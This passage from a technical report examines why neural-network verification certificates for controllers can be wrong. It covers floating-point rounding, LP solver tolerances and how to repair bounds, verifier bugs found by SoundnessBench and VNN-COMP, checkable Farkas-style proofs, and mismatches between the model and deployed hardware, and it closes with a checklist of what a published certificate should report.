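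### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

The proofs in the earlier sections assume exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can make a certificate false. Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, an exact verifier that solves mixed-integer programs with Gurobi. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove the classification robust, then made tiny random changes to the image in the certified box that was closest to being misclassified.

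"Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" reports tests on 64 images, each with five ways of computing the same network on a CPU or GPU. In 82 of the 320 cases, the tests found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had proved that none existed. Of those 82 cases, 32 came from the GPU method with the largest rounding errors.

CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so its loose bounds kept it from certifying borderline cases. This protection is accidental, since Jia and Rinard could make CROWN give false certificates too when they designed the network's weights themselves. They also warn that a safety margin, such as verifying a slightly larger ε, doesn't guarantee a correct certificate, because a network's weights can magnify rounding errors.

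An LP bound has an additional source of error because solvers stop once the constraints hold to within a tolerance, often about $10^{-6}$. The reported optimum can therefore be slightly too high. The repair mentioned earlier for PDLP also works for other solvers. It computes a valid bound from inaccurate dual values (one multiplier per constraint). Neumaier and Shcherbina described safe bounds for linear programs in 2004, and Jia and Rinard suggest building verifiers on such techniques.

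The constraints that determine the bound in the running example are $h_1-x\ge0$ and $0.25(x+1)-h_2\ge0$. For any multipliers $y_1,y_2\ge0$, subtracting $y_1$ times the first expression and $y_2$ times the second from $h_1-h_2$ gives

$$h_1-h_2\ \ge\ -0.25y_2+(y_1-0.25y_2)\,x+(1-y_1)\,h_1-(1-y_2)\,h_2 .$$

The exact multipliers are $y_1=0.25$ and $y_2=1$. They cancel the terms in $x$ and $h_2$, and the term in $h_1$ is at least zero, so the bound is −0.25.

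Suppose the solver stops early with $y_1=0.24$ and $y_2=0.98$. The constant term alone is −0.245, which is above the linear program's true minimum. The other terms no longer cancel:

$$-0.005x+0.76h_1-0.02h_2 .$$

Since $x \le 1$, $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \le 0.5$, these terms can lower the total by at most $0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015$. The valid bound is −0.26, which is still above action 2's −0.3, so it proves that action 1 beats action 2.

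The incorrect −0.245 would have done no harm here, because the network's true minimum is 0. With an exact relaxation, the same mistake would produce a false certificate. The repair works for any of the linear programs in this report:

1. Set negative multipliers on inequalities to zero. Multipliers on equalities may have either sign.
2. Work out the leftover coefficient of every variable.
3. Put each variable at whichever end of its range makes the total lowest.
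4. Add everything up, rounding each operation down, or use exact fractions.

The pre-activation bounds need the same care, with $l$ rounded down and $u$ rounded up.

Some tolerances are deliberate. In an example by Li and colleagues, the check on a Lyapunov function accepts $V(x_{t+1})<0.9\,V(x_t)+10^{-6}$. Without the added $10^{-6}$, the strict inequality would fail at the target, where both sides are zero. The proof therefore shows only that $V$ falls to about $10^{-5}$, which a reader would not know from the word "verified" alone.

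### Bugs in verifiers

Even with careful arithmetic, a bug in the verifier's code can produce a false proof. *SoundnessBench* exposed false proofs in three verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two had the same bug because they shared a library, which assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The developers have fixed that bug. Marabou's errors involved tanh networks and vision transformers, and their cause is still unknown.

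None of the tools produced a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks, which are the most similar to the networks used in most controllers. This is encouraging, but those networks contained only 31 of the hidden counterexamples.

The 2025 competition adopted the benchmark, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that every instance has a counterexample. Publishing this makes the test easier to game, because developers can assume the answer is always "false". Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary instances to prevent that.

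Tests can also catch the opposite error, a false report that a safe network is unsafe. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, 2026) build networks that are robust by construction. One design, like the running example, subtracts one ReLU from another that has the same input but a larger constant. The difference can never be negative, but a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately may be unable to prove this. They tested five verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one bug.

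In the 2026 competition, tools lost 150 points for each incorrect result and earned 10 for each correct one. Incorrect results included missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and 3,164 solved instances, while NeuralSAT had 94 and 2,637. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 incorrect results, and Vibecheck, which was written with an AI coding agent, had none. A false proof can still go undetected if no other tool finds a counterexample.

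### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. Then only the checker has to be correct, and it can be much simpler than the verifier.

To prove that action 1's Q-value is always above −0.3, for example, the verifier assumes the opposite, $h_1-h_2\le-0.3$. Adding the constraints with multipliers 0.25 and 1, and using $h_1\ge0$, gives $h_1-h_2\ge-0.25$. Together, these inequalities imply $-0.25\le-0.3$, which is false. The checker only has to multiply and add to confirm the contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

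If the verifier splits the problem into cases, the proof is a tree with one such contradiction at the end of each branch. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes this for Marabou. The checker confirms that the root of the tree matches the original question, then follows every branch and checks any tightened bounds. If a rounding error has made part of the proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The property may still be true, and a more precise solver can sometimes prove the part that failed.

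*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, so it has some of the weaknesses it is meant to catch. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a language in which they could also prove it correct. The competition's organisers aim to make proofs mandatory in the long term, but for now most users of fast verifiers have to trust the code.

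### Differences between the model and the machine

Even a correct proof about a network as written may not hold for the program that runs it, because computers round numbers. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In single precision, the format most networks use, the computer gets 0 if it does the addition first, because the format can't represent $2^{24}+1$, but 1 if it does the subtraction first.

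In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on a chosen type of hardware or with a chosen order of operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. This is mainly a danger when the network comes from an untrusted source.

Analysing the deployed code directly is not yet practical. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran general software verifiers on 912 problems for up to 15 minutes each. Most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong.

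More ordinary mismatches are easier to find:

- **Preprocessing.** Many controllers divide each reading by its typical spread before passing it to the network. If the spread is 0.5 metres, an ε of 0.1 at the network's input covers only 0.05 metres of sensor error.
- **Quantised weights.** Rounding the weights to save memory creates a different network, which needs its own certificate. Quantisation can also help. Jia and Rinard suggest making the steps between allowed values more than twice the largest possible rounding error, so that every computer rounds to the same result.
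- **Action limits.** In the one-state system from the closed-loop section, the certified bound says that $x$ is at most 0.6 after one step from 1. If the motor can't produce more than 0.2, $x$ is really 0.8.
- **Dynamics.** Wang and colleagues estimated the cart-pole's dynamics from simulated episodes and added an allowance for error. With 100 episodes, they could certify nearly as much as with the true linearised model. But the allowance came from resampling the data, so it holds only with high probability.

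Some sensor errors also fall outside the box. With Gaussian errors in two coordinates, about 9% of readings fall outside a box that extends two standard deviations in each direction. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that is about one reading a second. Extending the box to five standard deviations cuts this to about one a day, but makes the box 2.5 times as wide. Real sensors also fail in ways that a Gaussian model doesn't predict.

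### Q-values that never converged

A certificate for a Q-network also assumes that its Q-values are right. Everett and colleagues suggest an allowance of $\alpha$ for errors in every Q-value, which widens the certificate by $2\alpha$ but doesn't change the chosen action. In the running example with the full LP and $\alpha=0.1$, the lower bounds fall from −0.25 and −0.3 to −0.35 and −0.4, and the certificate widens from 1.0 to 1.2. The controller still takes action 1, but action 2's true value could now be as high as −0.2, so the bounds no longer prove that action 1 is better. The same is true for any $\alpha$ above 0.025.

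The choice is unaffected only if the allowance is the same for every action. If it were 0.1 for action 1 and 0.02 for action 2, the lower bounds would be −0.35 and −0.32, and the controller would switch to action 2.

Comparing predicted Q-values with the rewards the controller actually earns can reveal a large $\alpha$, but it can't rule one out in states that the test runs never visit.

### What a published certificate should report

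To let others repeat these checks, a published certificate should include:

- the exact inequality it proves, with the value of the bound and the margin by which the property holds
- the perturbation set in physical units, and the share of real readings that fell outside it in testing
- the network file that runs on the machine, including preprocessing, quantisation and action limits
- the hardware, number format and software for which the bound holds, which Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to state
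- the verifier's version and settings, every tolerance it used, and whether the bound allows for rounding
- the multipliers or the full proof, and a program that checks them
- the lowest value that an attack found, the input that produced it, and the number of steps and restarts
- the number of states tested, with "unknown" results counted separately from proofs and counterexamples
- for a closed-loop claim, the equations of motion, their assumed error, the starting set, the time between control updates and the time covered
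- for a claim about Q-values, the assumed $\alpha$ and the evidence for it
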